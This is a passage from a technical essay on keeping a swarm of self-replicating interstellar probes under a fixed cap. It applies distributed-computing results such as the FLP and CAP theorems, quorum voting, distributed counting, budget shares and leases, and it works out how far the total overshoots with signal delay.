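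These proofs concern computers, but they assume only that no message arrives in less than d, so they also apply to probes. For two probes 1,000 light-years apart, d is at least 1,000 years, or two of Freitas's building periods. Many probes can wait at the same time, but every new build requires another wait. A split budget avoids this wait because a probe never has to check the total.

Lamport's 1978 paper describes a procedure that could number every build exactly. Each machine stamps its requests with a counter that it moves forward whenever a message arrives with a later stamp, and an agreed ranking of the machines breaks ties. A machine can determine its request's place in the order once it has received a message with a later stamp from every other machine. Lamport acknowledged that if one machine fails, the others wait for it indefinitely. The procedure also assumes a fixed set of machines.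 Probes would have to keep extending the list of those they must hear from, and news of the newest probes would arrive last.

### How far the total overshoots

Suppose the makers accept an out-of-date count and order a halt when it reaches some number N. The final number of probes then depends on how they multiply while the count and the order are in transit. Two simple cases, calculated here rather than taken from studies of probes, give a sense of the range.

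In the first, probes spread outward from home in a sphere whose surface advances at a fraction β of light speed. They fill each region to the same density as the front passes and then stop building there. Let β be 0.1. After 10,000 years the front is 1,000 light-years out, but an observer at home sees it at 909 light-years, where it was 909 years ago. If home orders a halt at that moment, the signal catches the front at 1,111 light-years. In general, after t years the visible radius is βt/(1 + β) and the final radius is βt/(1 − β). The number of probes grows with the cube of the radius, so the final total is

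N × ((1 + β)/(1 − β))³.

At β = 0.1 this is 1.8N. About 1.33N probes already existed when home sent the order, and they built the rest while the order was travelling.

Probes on the front would do better to keep their own tallies and stop replicating when the count reaches a limit N than to wait for an order. Announcements arrive quickly from neighbouring probes and late from the far side of the sphere, so each tally lags behind the true total. If every probe's announcements reach every other probe, the final total is N(1 + β)³/(1 − β), where β is the front's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

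| Speed of the front (fraction of light speed) | Final total if home orders the halt | Final total if each probe keeps its own tally | Count at which home must order the halt for a cap of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.06N | 1.04N | 942,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.83N | 1.48N | 548,000 |
| 0.5 | 27N | 6.75N | 37,000 |

Freitas's probes belong near the top row because their front would advance at just under 1 per cent of light speed. They cruise at 12 per cent, but they spend a thousand years at each star, and the stars are ten light-years apart. Slow reproduction keeps the count fairly current even over long distances. The overshoot is also smaller once the sphere outgrows the thickness of the Galaxy's disc, because the total then grows more nearly with the square of the radius. A halt ordered from home would then give about 1.5N at β = 0.1 and 9N at β = 0.5.

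Ordering the halt early, as in the last column, works only if home knows how fast the front will move. If the makers plan for a speed of 0.1 and the front moves at 0.2, a halt ordered at 548,000 leaves about 1.85 million probes. If they did know the speed and density in advance, they would hardly need a count, because they could forbid building beyond a fixed distance from home, much as Benford suggested. The count is useful mainly for catching growth that nobody predicted, and a safety margin based on a prediction may be too small for that growth.

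In the second case, numbers keep doubling everywhere. This can't last if each star gets only one probe, because nearby stars run out, but one small moon has material for about 40,000 ships. If numbers double every T years and the total delay is L years, the final total is

N × 2^(L/T).

The delay includes the age of the news and the travel time of the order. For probes 1,000 light-years from home, L is 2,000 years. If every probe, new ones included, built a copy every 500 years, the population would double four times in that period and reach 16N. At 100 light-years, the same probes would reach 1.3N. With a doubling time of 50 years, the population at 1,000 light-years would multiply by about a trillion, except that the material would run out first.

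Forecasting errors also matter more when growth is exponential. To keep the population from exceeding a million with a delay of 2,000 years and a doubling time of 500, home would have to order the halt at 62,500 probes. If the doubling time turned out to be 400 years, the population would reach two million.

Local tallies help here too. If two compact groups are 1,000 light-years apart, each counts its own builds at once and the other group's a thousand years late. Neither can exceed N alone, so together they can't exceed 2N, however fast they grow. A stop order from a station halfway between them would allow the total to reach 4N if numbers doubled every 500 years. But the guarantee weakens with more groups, and a hundred widely separated ones might reach 100N.

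Both cases assume that every probe obeys. A probe with a broken receiver never receives the order to stop and keeps building. The makers could instead allow a probe to build only while it keeps receiving messages telling it to continue. A lost message would then stop construction, but the delay, and so the overshoot, would be the same. Counting can therefore enforce a loose cap if the makers order the halt early enough and every probe complies, but enforcing an exact cap this way requires the long waits that Attiya and Welch proved necessary.

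### Approximate counts with fewer messages

If each of a million probes reported to every other, each would receive about a million announcements, or about a trillion in all. Computer scientists have studied how to keep a running total with much less traffic. In their standard model, k sites observe events and report to one coordinator, which must have a good estimate of the total at all times. In a common variant, according to *A Communication-Efficient Distributed Data Structure for Top-k and k-Select Queries* (2017), the coordinator only has to decide whether a total has reached a given threshold, as it would before ordering probes to halt. *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (2011) cites the power used by radios in sensor networks as one reason to limit messages, and interstellar transmitters would presumably need far more power.

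In the simplest method, each site reports only when its own count has grown by a set fraction ε since its last report. With ε at 1 per cent, a site that observes 10,000 events sends fewer than 600 messages, most of them after the first hundred events. If reports arrive instantly, the coordinator's total is never more than about 1 per cent behind. Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer (2025), in *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting*, trace this method to a 2006 paper and state that k sites observing N events in total send a number of messages proportional to (k/ε) log N. No method without randomness can use substantially fewer messages.

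Random reporting reduces the k in that formula to its square root when ε is small enough. *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks* (Huang, Yi and Zhang, 2011) describes a protocol in which a site reports each event with a certain probability, and the coordinator estimates how many events it has missed. The saving requires messages in both directions, because the coordinator has to keep lowering the probability as the total grows.

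Huang, Yi and Zhang's analysis assumes that events do not depend on the published estimates. Probes that use the estimate to decide whether to build would violate that assumption, even without malicious intent. Cohen and colleagues showed that such a violation can make the count unreliable. Their attacker sends events to one site until the estimate changes, which reveals that the site has just reported, and then moves on to the next. The estimate for a site tends to be too high just after it reports, and these errors add up. Under this attack the count would be too high, so probes would stop early rather than late.

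The protocol that Cohen and colleagues propose instead withstands such attacks. At the start of each round, the coordinator collects exact counts from all sites and broadcasts the total. During the round, whenever an event occurs at a site, that site sends a bare "1" with a fixed probability, and the round ends after k of these messages. The estimate does not depend on where events occur, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing the sites. At any given time, the estimate is within the chosen error with 99 per cent probability, which is good enough for a running total but does not guarantee that the cap will hold.

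Distance is a bigger obstacle. *Monitoring of Domain-Related Problems in Distributed Data Streams* (2017), as is usual in this field, treats messages as instantaneous and measures only how many are sent. With 100 regional stations and an error of 1 per cent, Cohen and colleagues' protocol would start a new round each time the total grew by about 10 per cent, which means roughly 145 rounds on the way to a million probes. If the farthest stations were 1,000 light-years from the coordinator, collecting the counts for each round would take 2,000 years. A population that doubled every 500 years would grow by 10 per cent in about 70, so the counts would be long out of date before the round began. The results on message numbers still apply to probes, but the accuracy figures hold only when the population changes little during a round trip.

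The coordinator could set an upper limit on the total by allowing each station to build only a certain number of probes beyond its last report until a reply arrives. Whatever the delay, the true total could then never exceed the reported total plus all outstanding allowances. To protect the cap, the allowances would have to add up to no more than the difference between the cap and the reported total, so each would be a share of a replication budget.

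## Reaching agreement on who may build the next probe

Two probes that read the same count can both conclude that the last place under the cap is free, and build. To prevent this, they would have to agree on which of them gets the place before either builds. Computer scientists call this consensus, where separate machines start with different proposals and all reach the same decision.

### A vote on one build

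The simplest method is to have a single station approve requests in the order they arrive, as long as the total is below the cap. Each probe waits one round trip for its answer. But if the station breaks down, no probe can get permission to build.

A quorum vote does not depend on any one machine. The quorum is the set of machines that must answer before a decision counts, such as any three out of five. To claim the 500th place, a probe asks all five voters, and it may build once three have voted for it. Each voter supports only one request for that place. Any two groups of three share at least one voter, so two probes can't both win the same place. The vote still works if two of the voters are dead.

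A quorum must be larger when voters may give false answers. *Stingray* (Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias, 2025) describes how this works in Sui, a blockchain (a payment ledger that many machines keep jointly). Sui has 3f + 1 voting machines, of which up to f may misbehave, and a quorum is 2f + 1. Any two quorums share at least f + 1 machines, so at least one honest machine is in both. A user sends a payment request to all the machines, which check it, lock the money against rival requests and return signatures. The user collects a quorum of signatures into a certificate and sends it back to the machines, which carry out the payment and sign again. Once a quorum has signed this second time, the payment is final, even if the set of voting machines later changes.

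This procedure takes two round trips. The distance in the table is from the probe to the farthest voter whose answer it needs, and the last column uses Freitas's figure of one ship every 500 years.

| Distance to the farthest voter needed | Certificate (one round trip) | Final result (two round trips) | Ships one factory could build before the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 40 years | 0.08 |
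| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 4,000 years | 8 |
| 100,000 light-years | 200,000 years | 400,000 years | 800 |

A simple majority vote needs only the nearest half of the voters. If voters lay evenly across the Galaxy's disc, half of them would be within 35,000 light-years of a probe at the centre, or within 58,000 of a probe at the edge, so one round trip would still take between 71,000 and 116,000 years. By comparison, Shapiro and colleagues estimate that an update in Spanner/F1, a database that keeps distant data centres synchronized, takes about a tenth of a second.

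Voters can approve many requests at once, so the delay need not limit how many probes the mission builds per century. A factory can also start work before it has an answer, if only finished probes count toward the cap. When the necessary voters are all within 250 light-years, a signal's round trip takes no longer than the 500 years of construction. A refusal would then leave the factory with a nearly finished probe that it is not allowed to complete.

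Rival requests can add further rounds. If three probes apply for one place, the five votes may split two, two and one. A voter can't safely switch its vote, because it can't tell whether the probe it first supported already has three votes. In Sui, two conflicting requests from the same user can lock the money for up to 24 hours. Sridhar and colleagues shorten this by passing the conflict to a full consensus protocol, which can resolve it in less than a second. Between stars, each extra round would take at least another round trip.

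### Voters that multiply and drift apart

A majority is easy to define for five fixed voters but harder to define for a population of probes that keeps growing. Suppose four new probes join the original five, raising the majority from three votes to five. Three of the original probes have not heard about the newcomers and still treat three votes as a majority. Those three could approve one build while the other six approve another, and no voter would belong to both groups.

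The usual remedy is to have the existing voters decide each change of membership. This keeps successive majorities overlapping, but each change then takes at least one more signal round trip, and the population may have grown again before the change is complete.

The makers could instead restrict the vote to a fixed group, such as the first hundred probes. Those probes would stay near home while the frontier moved away. At 2,500 light-years, a signal's round trip takes 5,000 years, the longest life that Freitas allowed for a factory. Voters would therefore need replacing while requests were still on the way. If 51 of the hundred failed before being replaced, no vote could pass again. The replacements would also count toward the cap.

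Probes might also vote knowing only roughly how many of them there are. Korman and Kutten (2013), in *Controller and estimator for dynamic networks*, describe a method that keeps every machine's estimate of the network's size within a fixed factor of the true size, and they note its use in majority votes. If the estimate is 1,000 and may be off by a factor of 1.2, there are at most 1,200 machines, so 601 votes are certain to be a majority. If it may be off by a factor of more than about 1.4 (the square root of two), the number of votes needed for certainty can exceed the number of machines. The method keeps its estimates accurate by making new machines wait for permission to join, so if that permission also required a vote, they would have to wait for the vote as well.

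The distances between voters also change. Neighbouring stars typically move past one another at tens of kilometres per second. At 30 kilometres per second, a star moves about ten light-years relative to its neighbour every 100,000 years. A compact group of voters will gradually scatter, and its votes will take longer.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Two well-known theorems seem to suggest that agreement is not just slow but impossible. Both depend on assumptions that only partly fit probes.

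Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), considered machines that must choose between 0 and 1. All machines that decide must choose the same value, and each value must be a possible outcome. The machines follow fixed rules, without randomness. Every message arrives intact and exactly once, but may take any length of time. The machines have no synchronized clocks and can't tell a dead machine from a slow one. Under these conditions, if even one machine may stop without warning, no procedure can both rule out conflicting decisions and guarantee that some machine eventually decides.

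In the proof, a situation is open if either outcome is still possible. Fischer and colleagues first show that at least one starting situation is open. They arrange the starting situations in a chain, each differing from the next in one machine's initial value. If no situation were open, two neighbours in the chain would have different outcomes. But if the machine that differs between them never responds, the others have the same information in both cases and must reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. They then show that from any open situation, the machines can receive any message waiting for delivery and still end up in an open situation. Repeating this step forever delivers every message without producing a decision. No machine has to fail in this sequence. The possibility of a failure is enough, because it prevents the machines from waiting until all of them have answered.

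Fischer and colleagues also give a procedure that always reaches a decision, however slow the messages are, if more than half of the machines are alive at the start and none dies during the vote. Each machine announces itself and waits until it has heard from enough others to make up a majority, itself included. It then announces its initial value and the names of those it heard from, and waits for the same information from every machine it heard from, every machine those heard from, and so on. From these lists, all the machines identify the same core group, which contains a majority, and apply an agreed rule to its members' initial values.

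Probes can also carry clocks, and light takes a known time to travel between stars, so a probe can work out when an answer is overdue. The theorem allows for neither clocks nor known travel times. Fischer and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out practical solutions. They suggest making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring only that a decision comes with probability 1.

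An overdue answer does not prove that the other probe is dead, since its transmitter may have failed or a relay may have broken. A second theorem covers such partitions, periods in which two groups of machines cannot exchange messages. Gilbert and Lynch proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), and it is now called the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A system is consistent if it behaves as if a single machine handled all requests one at a time, and available if every working machine eventually answers every request it receives. No system can guarantee both if the network may lose any number of messages.

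To prove this, suppose the network loses all messages between two groups of probes, and one group records that it has taken the last place under the cap. A probe in the other group later asks whether any place is free. Its group has received the same messages as if nobody had taken the place, so it must wrongly answer yes. Gilbert and Lynch show that the contradiction remains when machines have clocks and there is a known limit on message delay. But clocks let a machine detect a lost message by waiting for one round trip plus the processing time. The system can then give correct answers whenever no messages are lost. Without clocks it can't guarantee even this, since a machine can't distinguish a lost message from a late one.

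The CAP theorem sets no deadline for availability, so an answer that takes 200,000 years still counts. Distance alone is therefore not a partition. If every message arrives within a known time and the voters keep working, every probe will eventually get a correct answer, though no sooner than Attiya and Welch's bound allows. Only failures can prevent an answer altogether, and even then the limit on probes holds if those without an answer do not build. Gilbert and Lynch mention quorums and a single designated machine as methods that may stop answering during a partition but give no wrong answers.

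### One unit and two isolated probes

Waiting thousands of years for each vote would defeat the purpose of a self-replicating probe, so the makers might want probes to build without waiting. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain what that requires in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. They write about AI agents that share a spending limit and pass parts of it to other agents, but the argument applies to any budget.

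Suppose two probes know that one unit remains and that it belongs to neither of them in particular, and then a partition separates them. The makers want each probe to act on local information alone, so either probe must be able to build if it is the only one to find a suitable site. If both find sites, each has the same information as if it were the only one, so both build, using the same unit twice. This can happen without any crashes or memory faults. Random choice doesn't prevent it, because if each probe sometimes builds when it alone has found a site, there is a chance that both will build when both have found one.

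If probes must make a decision before a signal could arrive, distance partitions their network just as a fault would.

Probes can build without asking only if each unit of the budget already has one owner. A tie-breaking rule does not remove this requirement. If both probes know that the one with the lower serial number takes the unit, that probe already owns it. Taking turns fails because each probe would need to know that the other had not used the unit on an earlier turn. Zhu and Wang prove that with exclusive ownership, each side of a partition can spend only the units it held when the partition began, so the total stays within the budget. A side that uses up its units must wait until contact resumes.

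Database researchers have more general tests for when separate machines can act without coordinating. One, invariant confluence, checks whether two copies of a database that have each changed in permitted ways will still obey the rules when merged. The rule "no more than B probes" fails. If both copies start with one place left and each adds a probe, the merged record contains B + 1 probes. The rule "no probe may use more than its own share" passes, because only one probe writes each usage record.

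The CALM ("consistency as logical monotonicity") results distinguish conclusions that later information can overturn from those it can't. Without coordinating, probes can establish a stable property, such as a minimum number built, but not that a place under the limit is still free. Zhu and Wang cite both tests and note that a shared unit needs coordination, because using it in one location removes an option in another.

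Shapiro and colleagues give the example of a man who has a prescription for one box of aspirin. He and an accomplice present it at the same time in two towns. Each pharmacy checks its copy of the record, finds one box remaining and hands it over. Each check was correct when the pharmacy made it, but nothing stopped the other pharmacy from dispensing the box before the sale. If the doctor had assigned the prescription to one of the pharmacies, the other would have refused to fill it.

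### Spending from an account with one owner

Digital money has the same problem, since nobody should be able to spend a coin twice. Bitcoin and many later systems solve it by putting all payments in a single order, which requires consensus. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) showed that consensus is unnecessary when every account has just one owner. The owner alone decides the order of the account's payments, and everyone else only has to check that the account contains enough money.

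The consensus number of a kind of shared object is the largest number of machines that can reach consensus by using it together with ordinary shared memory. An account with k owners has consensus number k, so single-owner accounts don't enable even two machines to agree. According to *The Consensus Number of Untraceable Cryptocurrencies* (2026), nobody can build an object with a higher consensus number out of objects with lower ones. Probes that can draw on the same budget therefore need a procedure for reaching agreement with each other.

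Machines can use a shared account to agree on which one of them is chosen. For example, three machines share an account containing 6 units. Machine 1 tries to withdraw 5 units, machine 2 tries to withdraw 4, and machine 3 tries to withdraw 3. Any two of these withdrawals add up to at least 7, so only one can succeed. The remaining balance is 1, 2 or 3, which is the number of the machine that succeeded. All three machines can read the balance, so they agree on the winner.

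For machines that communicate by messages and may misbehave, Guerraoui and colleagues replace consensus with secure broadcast, which ensures that all correct machines receive the same messages from a given sender in the same order. Each payment takes one broadcast, which also lists the incoming payments it depends on. The payer must wait for its own message to come back through the system before making another payment. In a trial with up to 100 machines, this method handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as a consensus-based system, with as little as half the delay.

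The saving would be smaller between stars, because the broadcast still has to cover the distance. To prevent a dishonest sender from telling different machines different things, the broadcast needs replies from a quorum. This takes at least one round trip, or 2,000 years for machines 1,000 light-years apart. The broadcast still avoids the extra rounds that rival requests can cause, and it works under the conditions in which Fischer and colleagues proved that consensus can fail to finish.

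Probes that follow their program would not need the broadcast, because a handoff involves only the parent and the child. The broadcast would protect only against an owner that uses the same unit twice.

### Votes within a region, budgets between regions

Voting is practical over short distances and budgets work over any distance, so the makers could combine them. They could divide the explored space into regions and give each region a pool of units that its probes share. The probes within a region would vote on how to use the pool, and no region could use another's units.

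A region of probes that shares the right to build is essentially a shared account. *CryptoConcurrency* (2022) describes a payment system in which the owners of each account run consensus only among themselves. Guerraoui and colleagues propose a similar arrangement and add that if the owners' voting procedure fails, only their account may become unusable. Likewise, a region of probes that could not complete a vote would stop building without affecting other regions.

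At the density of stars near the Sun, a region 100 light-years across contains about 2,000 stars. A signal takes 200 years to make a round trip across it. Even a complete vote, which needs two round trips, would take 400 years, less than the 500 years it takes to build a ship. News of new voters would spread across the region within a century.

A shared pool leaves fewer units unused than individual shares do. In the earlier calculation, about 60 per cent of an equally divided budget for a million probes was wasted at barren stars. In a regional pool, a probe at a barren star takes up only the unit used to build it, and its neighbours can use the rest as long as the voters can still communicate.

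Sridhar and colleagues give each voter an allowance of signatures, so the voters don't need to decide on every build in turn. With 100 voters, of whom up to 33 may be dishonest, and a quorum of 67, every quorum contains at least 34 honest voters. If the pool holds 1,000 units, each voter may sign for 500 builds. The 67 honest voters can provide 33,500 signatures, and each build needs at least 34 of these, so no more than 985 builds can go ahead, even if the dishonest voters sign without limit. If all the voters are honest and sign everything, they use up their allowances after 500 builds and have to compare records before using the rest of the pool.

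Regions can also transfer unused units. For example, the sending region votes to deduct 10,000 units, then transmits a signed message that the receiving region may accept only once. The message takes 1,000 years to travel 1,000 light-years, but the cap holds even if the sender gets no reply. Neither region can use the units in transit, and if the message never arrives, they stay out of use. A region in the crowded interior could send surplus units outward as soon as it had them, rather than wait for frontier regions to request them.

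### Permits that travel through a tree

Computer scientists have also designed systems that store permits in a network and send them where machines need them. Korman and Kutten credit Afek, Awerbuch, Plotkin and Saks with identifying the problem and building an efficient solution, called an (M, W)-controller. The controller may issue at most M permits. If it refuses a request, it must eventually grant at least M − W others, leaving at most W permits unused. With M = 1,000 and W = 100, it may refuse a request only if it eventually grants at least 900 others.

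One intended use of the controller is to give new machines permission to join the network. The original controller worked on a tree that grows only when new machines attach at the tips, much as a family tree of probes does. All permits start at the root, which for probes would be the home star. When a machine requests a permit, the request moves up the tree until it reaches a suitable package of permits.

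The size of a package roughly matches the distance it has to travel. Suppose a machine 64 links from the root makes a request and no packages lie in between. Leaving out constant factors, the root sends 64 permits to a point 32 links from the machine. Half stay there and the rest move on to a point 16 links from the machine, where they divide again. This continues until one permit reaches the machine. Later requests from the same area can use the packages left along the way. If each link were ten light-years long, the round trip for the first request would take 1,280 years, and a later request that found a permit eight links away would take 160.

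The number of messages the controller needs depends on how much waste the makers accept. *New bounds for the controller problem* gives the lowest known number as proportional to N log² N × log(M/(W + 1)), where N is the number of machines that have ever existed.

For a million permits, the last factor is about 20 if the controller may waste none and about 3.3 if it may waste a tenth of them.

Probes would gain less from this than the example suggests. With the settings Korman and Kutten specify for a network of up to a million machines, the root leaves packages along the way only for machines more than 176 links away, and this threshold rises as the permitted waste falls. A million probes, one per star, would all fit within about 400 light-years of home, or about 40 links, so every request would go to the home star and back, as it would with a single station. The makers could place packages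 closer together, but they would then need a new proof of how many permits the system might waste.

Korman and Kutten extended the controller to trees that also lose machines, provided each departing machine first passes its permits to its parent. Their method does not handle sudden crashes. If a collision with a dust grain destroyed a probe, its package of permits would be lost, and the waste could exceed W.

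## Lost shares and the danger of reissuing them

When an accident destroys a probe and the budget units aboard, the cap still holds, but the mission ends with fewer probes than its makers allowed. If the shortfall is large, they may want to replace the lost units. To do so safely, they must first be sure that no probe can ever use the old ones.

### How much of the budget survives

No published study gives a failure rate for handoffs between probes, so the figures here are an original calculation with assumed rates. Suppose each handoff fails with probability q, and a failure destroys the child and its whole share before the child can build anything. Under equal division, half of the budget changes hands in each doubling, and on average a fraction q of that half disappears. The expected fraction left after G doublings is therefore

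(1 − q/2)^G.

If 5 per cent of handoffs fail, 39 per cent of the budget remains after 37 doublings, so a cap of 137 billion would yield about 54 billion working probes. The table gives the expected number of working probes as a percentage of the cap. In the last column, the parent keeps all the remaining units, so a failed handoff loses only the one unit used to make the child.

| Chance that a handoff fails | Equal halves, cap of about a million | Equal halves, cap of 137 billion | Parent keeps all units |
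|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 83% | 99% |
| 5% | 60% | 39% | 95% |
| 10% | 36% | 15% | 90% |
| 20% | 12% | 2% | 80% |

These are averages, and under equal division a mission's result depends heavily on its first few handoffs. A failure at the first handoff loses half the budget, or 69 billion places under the larger cap, while a failure in the last doubling loses one place. The first three doublings involve seven handoffs, each carrying at least an eighth of the budget. At a 5 per cent failure rate, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the seven fails.

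One-unit handoffs avoid these large losses, but they are slow, and an accident to the one parent ends the mission. As a compromise, a parent can launch each child with no units and radio the child its share after it lands, which also guards against barren sites. A failure in flight then loses one place instead of half the parent's budget. If four out of five failures happen in flight, the 137-billion mission would reach about 79 per cent of its cap instead of 39 per cent.

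A hard cap has to hold even in missions that lose few units, so the makers can never issue more than B − 1 units at the start, however many they expect to lose. At a 5 per cent failure rate, they would have to issue about 2.5 times the cap to cover the expected losses and bring the average total up to the cap. But in 70 per cent of missions the first seven handoffs all succeed, and the average total in those missions would be 8 per cent too high, or 11 billion probes over a cap of 137 billion. If the forecast was wrong and only 2 per cent of handoffs failed, the average total would be 1.7 times the cap.

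### Subtracting before adding

The cap depends on the parent subtracting the child's units before the child adds them. With a cap of 16, suppose the first probe has used one unit to build a child, has 14 left and wants to hand over 7. If it subtracts the 7 units first and the handoff then fails permanently, the parent has 7 units and the child has none. Those 7 units allow seven more probes, for a total of nine. If the child adds the 7 units first and the parent crashes before subtracting them, the child has 7 and the parent still has 14. The total can then reach 23, seven above the cap.

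Designers of digital cash for use without a network face the same choice. Fathi and Rahimi (2026), in *Intrinsic Value Modules*, describe a four-step transfer between two secure chips:

1. The receiver creates a new transfer number, stores it and sends a request.
2. The sender subtracts the amount, records the transfer as pending and signs a certificate that only this receiver can use, and only for this transfer number.
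3. The receiver checks the certificate, marks the number as used, adds the amount and returns a signed receipt.
4. The sender checks the receipt and deletes the pending record.

Each chip saves every change to permanent memory before it sends the message about that change. A breakdown after step 2 can lock up money but cannot create any. The design assumes that nobody can copy the chips or reset them to an earlier state, and Fathi and Rahimi do not claim that present hardware meets this standard.

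If a parent and child are 10 light-years apart, the request and the certificate would take a total of 20 years, and the receipt would reach the parent after 30 years. The two probes could save 10 years by agreeing on a transfer number before launch, while they are at the same site.

The transfer number also makes it safe to resend a certificate. A parent that hears nothing back may need to send it again, and a child that has already used the number returns the same receipt. Without the number, a child that received two copies of an instruction to add 7 units would add 14. *Scalable Eventually Consistent Counters over Unreliable Networks* (Almeida and Baquero, 2013) describes this problem in databases, where a client that gets no reply to "add one" can't tell whether the server has already done it. The Bounded Counter of Balegas and colleagues uses a different safeguard. When a replica asks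 another for more rights, it states how many it has received from that replica so far. If the other replica has already sent more than that, it ignores the request as a possible repeat.

A probe must also follow a safe order when it uses a unit. In Zhu and Wang's procedure for a software agent, the system first reserves a unit, then marks it as uncertain in a separate step before sending the request. If the system crashes between these two steps, it can prove that it sent nothing, so it takes the unit back. If it crashes after the second step, the unit stays uncertain, even if the request was never sent. Zhu and Wang tested the procedure by killing programs at such points nine times over ten test runs, and a separate checking program found no overspending.

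A factory would likewise mark a unit as uncertain before starting construction. If its controller then restarted, a half-built ship would show that the unit was in use. An empty dock would be harder to interpret, because the ship might already have left.

### Sealed transfers

While a certificate is on its way, its units have left the parent but not yet reached the child, so neither can spend them. Zhu and Wang call such a transfer sealed and count its units as in transit.

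Every sealed transfer has one decision record, which starts as pending and can change only once, to accepted or cancelled. It never changes just because time has passed. The sender can cancel and get the units back only if the receiver has not already accepted and the sender has proof that the receiver cannot accept later. Where the two sides have no way to settle this, Zhu and Wang disable cancellation and leave the units in transit indefinitely.

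Probes would most naturally keep the decision record with the child. The parent could then send a request to cancel, and the child would either report that it had already accepted or mark the transfer as cancelled and confirm this. The parent would have to wait one round trip for the answer, and would never get one if the child was dead. If the parent kept the record instead, it could cancel at once, but the child would need the parent's confirmation before using any units, which also takes a round trip.

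### The refund error

The most tempting mistake is to treat silence as proof of loss. Zhu and Wang give an example with two workers, A and B, who may make one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the network loses the reply. The controller waits, declares A dead and refunds A's permission, which B uses to make a second payment. A's original payment then goes through, so the workers have made three payments with permission for two.

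Suppose probes A and B have one unit each. B is close to their parent, and A is 50 light-years away from it. B uses its unit to build a ship. In year 0, A begins a ship that should take 500 years. Its transmitter then fails, and a factory breakdown slows the work. News of the finished ship should reach the parent in year 550. When none arrives, the parent sends a query and waits another 100 years for an answer. In year 650 it gives A's unit to B, which finishes a second ship in year 1150. But A had finished its own ship in year 900, so the two units have produced three probes.

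Waiting longer would not have solved the problem, because the parent can't tell a dead probe from a working probe with a broken transmitter. Zhu and Wang make their argument for networks in which a message may take any length of time. Between stars, the parent can at least rule out a late reply, but not a broken transmitter. It also can't rely on waiting out the 5,000 years that Freitas allowed a factory, because that figure is an estimate and A may have passed units to children that will outlive it.

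Even a report from A that its unit is unused would not make it safe to reissue the unit. The report is 50 years old when it arrives, and an order to give up the unit takes another 50 years to reach A. A could start building during that century.

Zhu and Wang tested the rule against refunds by having a program search every reachable state of a small model with two units and two actors. The program found no overspending in any of the 16,592 states. When they allowed a refund after a timeout, it found a failure within five steps.

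Mistakenly reissuing a larger share can push the total further over the cap. If the silent probe is the first child in a mission with a cap of 137 billion, the parent would be reissuing 69 billion places. If the child is still alive, the total could reach 206 billion.

### Proof that the old share is dead

A parent can safely reissue a unit if it has proof that the previous holder did not use it and never will. Zhu and Wang obtain this proof from a gateway, a checkpoint through which every payment must pass. The gateway first stops accepting requests made under the old permission, a step they call fencing. It then certifies that it never accepted the request in question. Both steps are needed because a request the gateway accepted before fencing may still be in progress, and a request it has no record of may still be on its way.

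Only a probe's own controller has access to its factory. A could delete its unused unit and then report that it had done so. This report would stay true because deletion is permanent, whereas a report that the unit is unused can go out of date. The exchange takes 100 years, which is tolerable, but it works only if A can receive and transmit. The parent has least reason to replace the shares of probes that can do both.

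Another probe could travel to A and check, but at 12 per cent of light speed the journey would take about 417 years, and its report would take 50 more to come back. Finding a wreck would not prove that A's share was unused, since A may have launched children before the accident. The visitor would also need A's stored records, undamaged and complete up until then.

Lost shares are easier to handle in data centres, because engineers can usually confirm that a centre has been destroyed. In the Bounded Counter, the rights of an unreachable data centre are unavailable until it reconnects. If it has failed permanently, Balegas and colleagues note that the other centres can recover its rights from their own copies of the table. However, those copies may lack the last few uses that the centre recorded. This would be a serious flaw for probes, because a ship launched just before an accident still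 exists even if nobody else received a record of the launch.

Some payment systems safely refund money after a fixed time. *Coral Protocol* (2025) proposes a system for payments among software agents in which a user places money in a vault on a shared ledger. After a six-hour grace period, the user can take back whatever the agents have not claimed. This is safe because every claim must go through the same ledger, so a late claimant finds the vault empty. A probe can build without drawing on a vault, so a late build would still go ahead.

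### Writing the share off

Without proof, the parent can give up the share for good. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, nobody can use a forfeited unit again. If a receipt turns up later, a note is added of what happened, but the unit stays forfeited. Forfeiture needs no message, clock or inspection, so it works however the probe failed. The drawback is the shortfall shown in the earlier table.

The parent could limit that loss by giving each child its share in small instalments, sending each new one only after the child reported how it had used the last. If the child fell silent, the parent would lose only one instalment. But a child that had used up its instalment would have to wait for the next one, and if the parent died, the units it was holding back would be lost too.

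### Shares that expire

The makers could also issue each share as a lease, a right that ends at a set time unless the issuer renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A computer with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy for that long without checking for changes, because the server won't change the file during the lease without the computer's approval. If the computer stops responding, the server waits for the lease to run out before changing the file.

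The holder always has less time than the issuer grants:

holder's term = issuer's term − message travel and processing time − allowance for clock error,

or zero if the result is negative. If a parent grants a lease of 2,000 years from the moment of sending, a probe 50 light-years away has the use of it for a little under 1,950.

If the holder's clock runs slow or the issuer's runs fast, the holder may go on using a right that the issuer has already given to another holder. The opposite errors only waste time. Gray and Cheriton require at minimum that the clocks drift apart by no more than a known amount. This drift is easy to allow for while the clocks work, since an accuracy of one part in a million keeps the error below two days in 5,000 years. If the holder's clock stops, the danger is far greater, because the lease would never end. The makers should therefore design the factory so that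 it cannot run without a working clock.

Relativity slows the holder's clock too. At 12 per cent of light speed, a probe's clock loses about three years during a 417-year flight. To be safe, the parent has to assume that the probe cruised for the whole lease, which adds 0.73 per cent to the wait, or 36 years for a 5,000-year lease. If the probe could travel at half the speed of light, the extra wait would be 15 per cent, or about 770 years. The calculation should use the probe's highest possible speed, even if its flight plan is slower.

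A lease must also cover work in progress. Zhu and Wang point out that expiry does not undo an action that has already begun. If a ship takes 500 years to build, a factory would have to start its last one at least 500 years before the lease ran out, or dismantle it unfinished.

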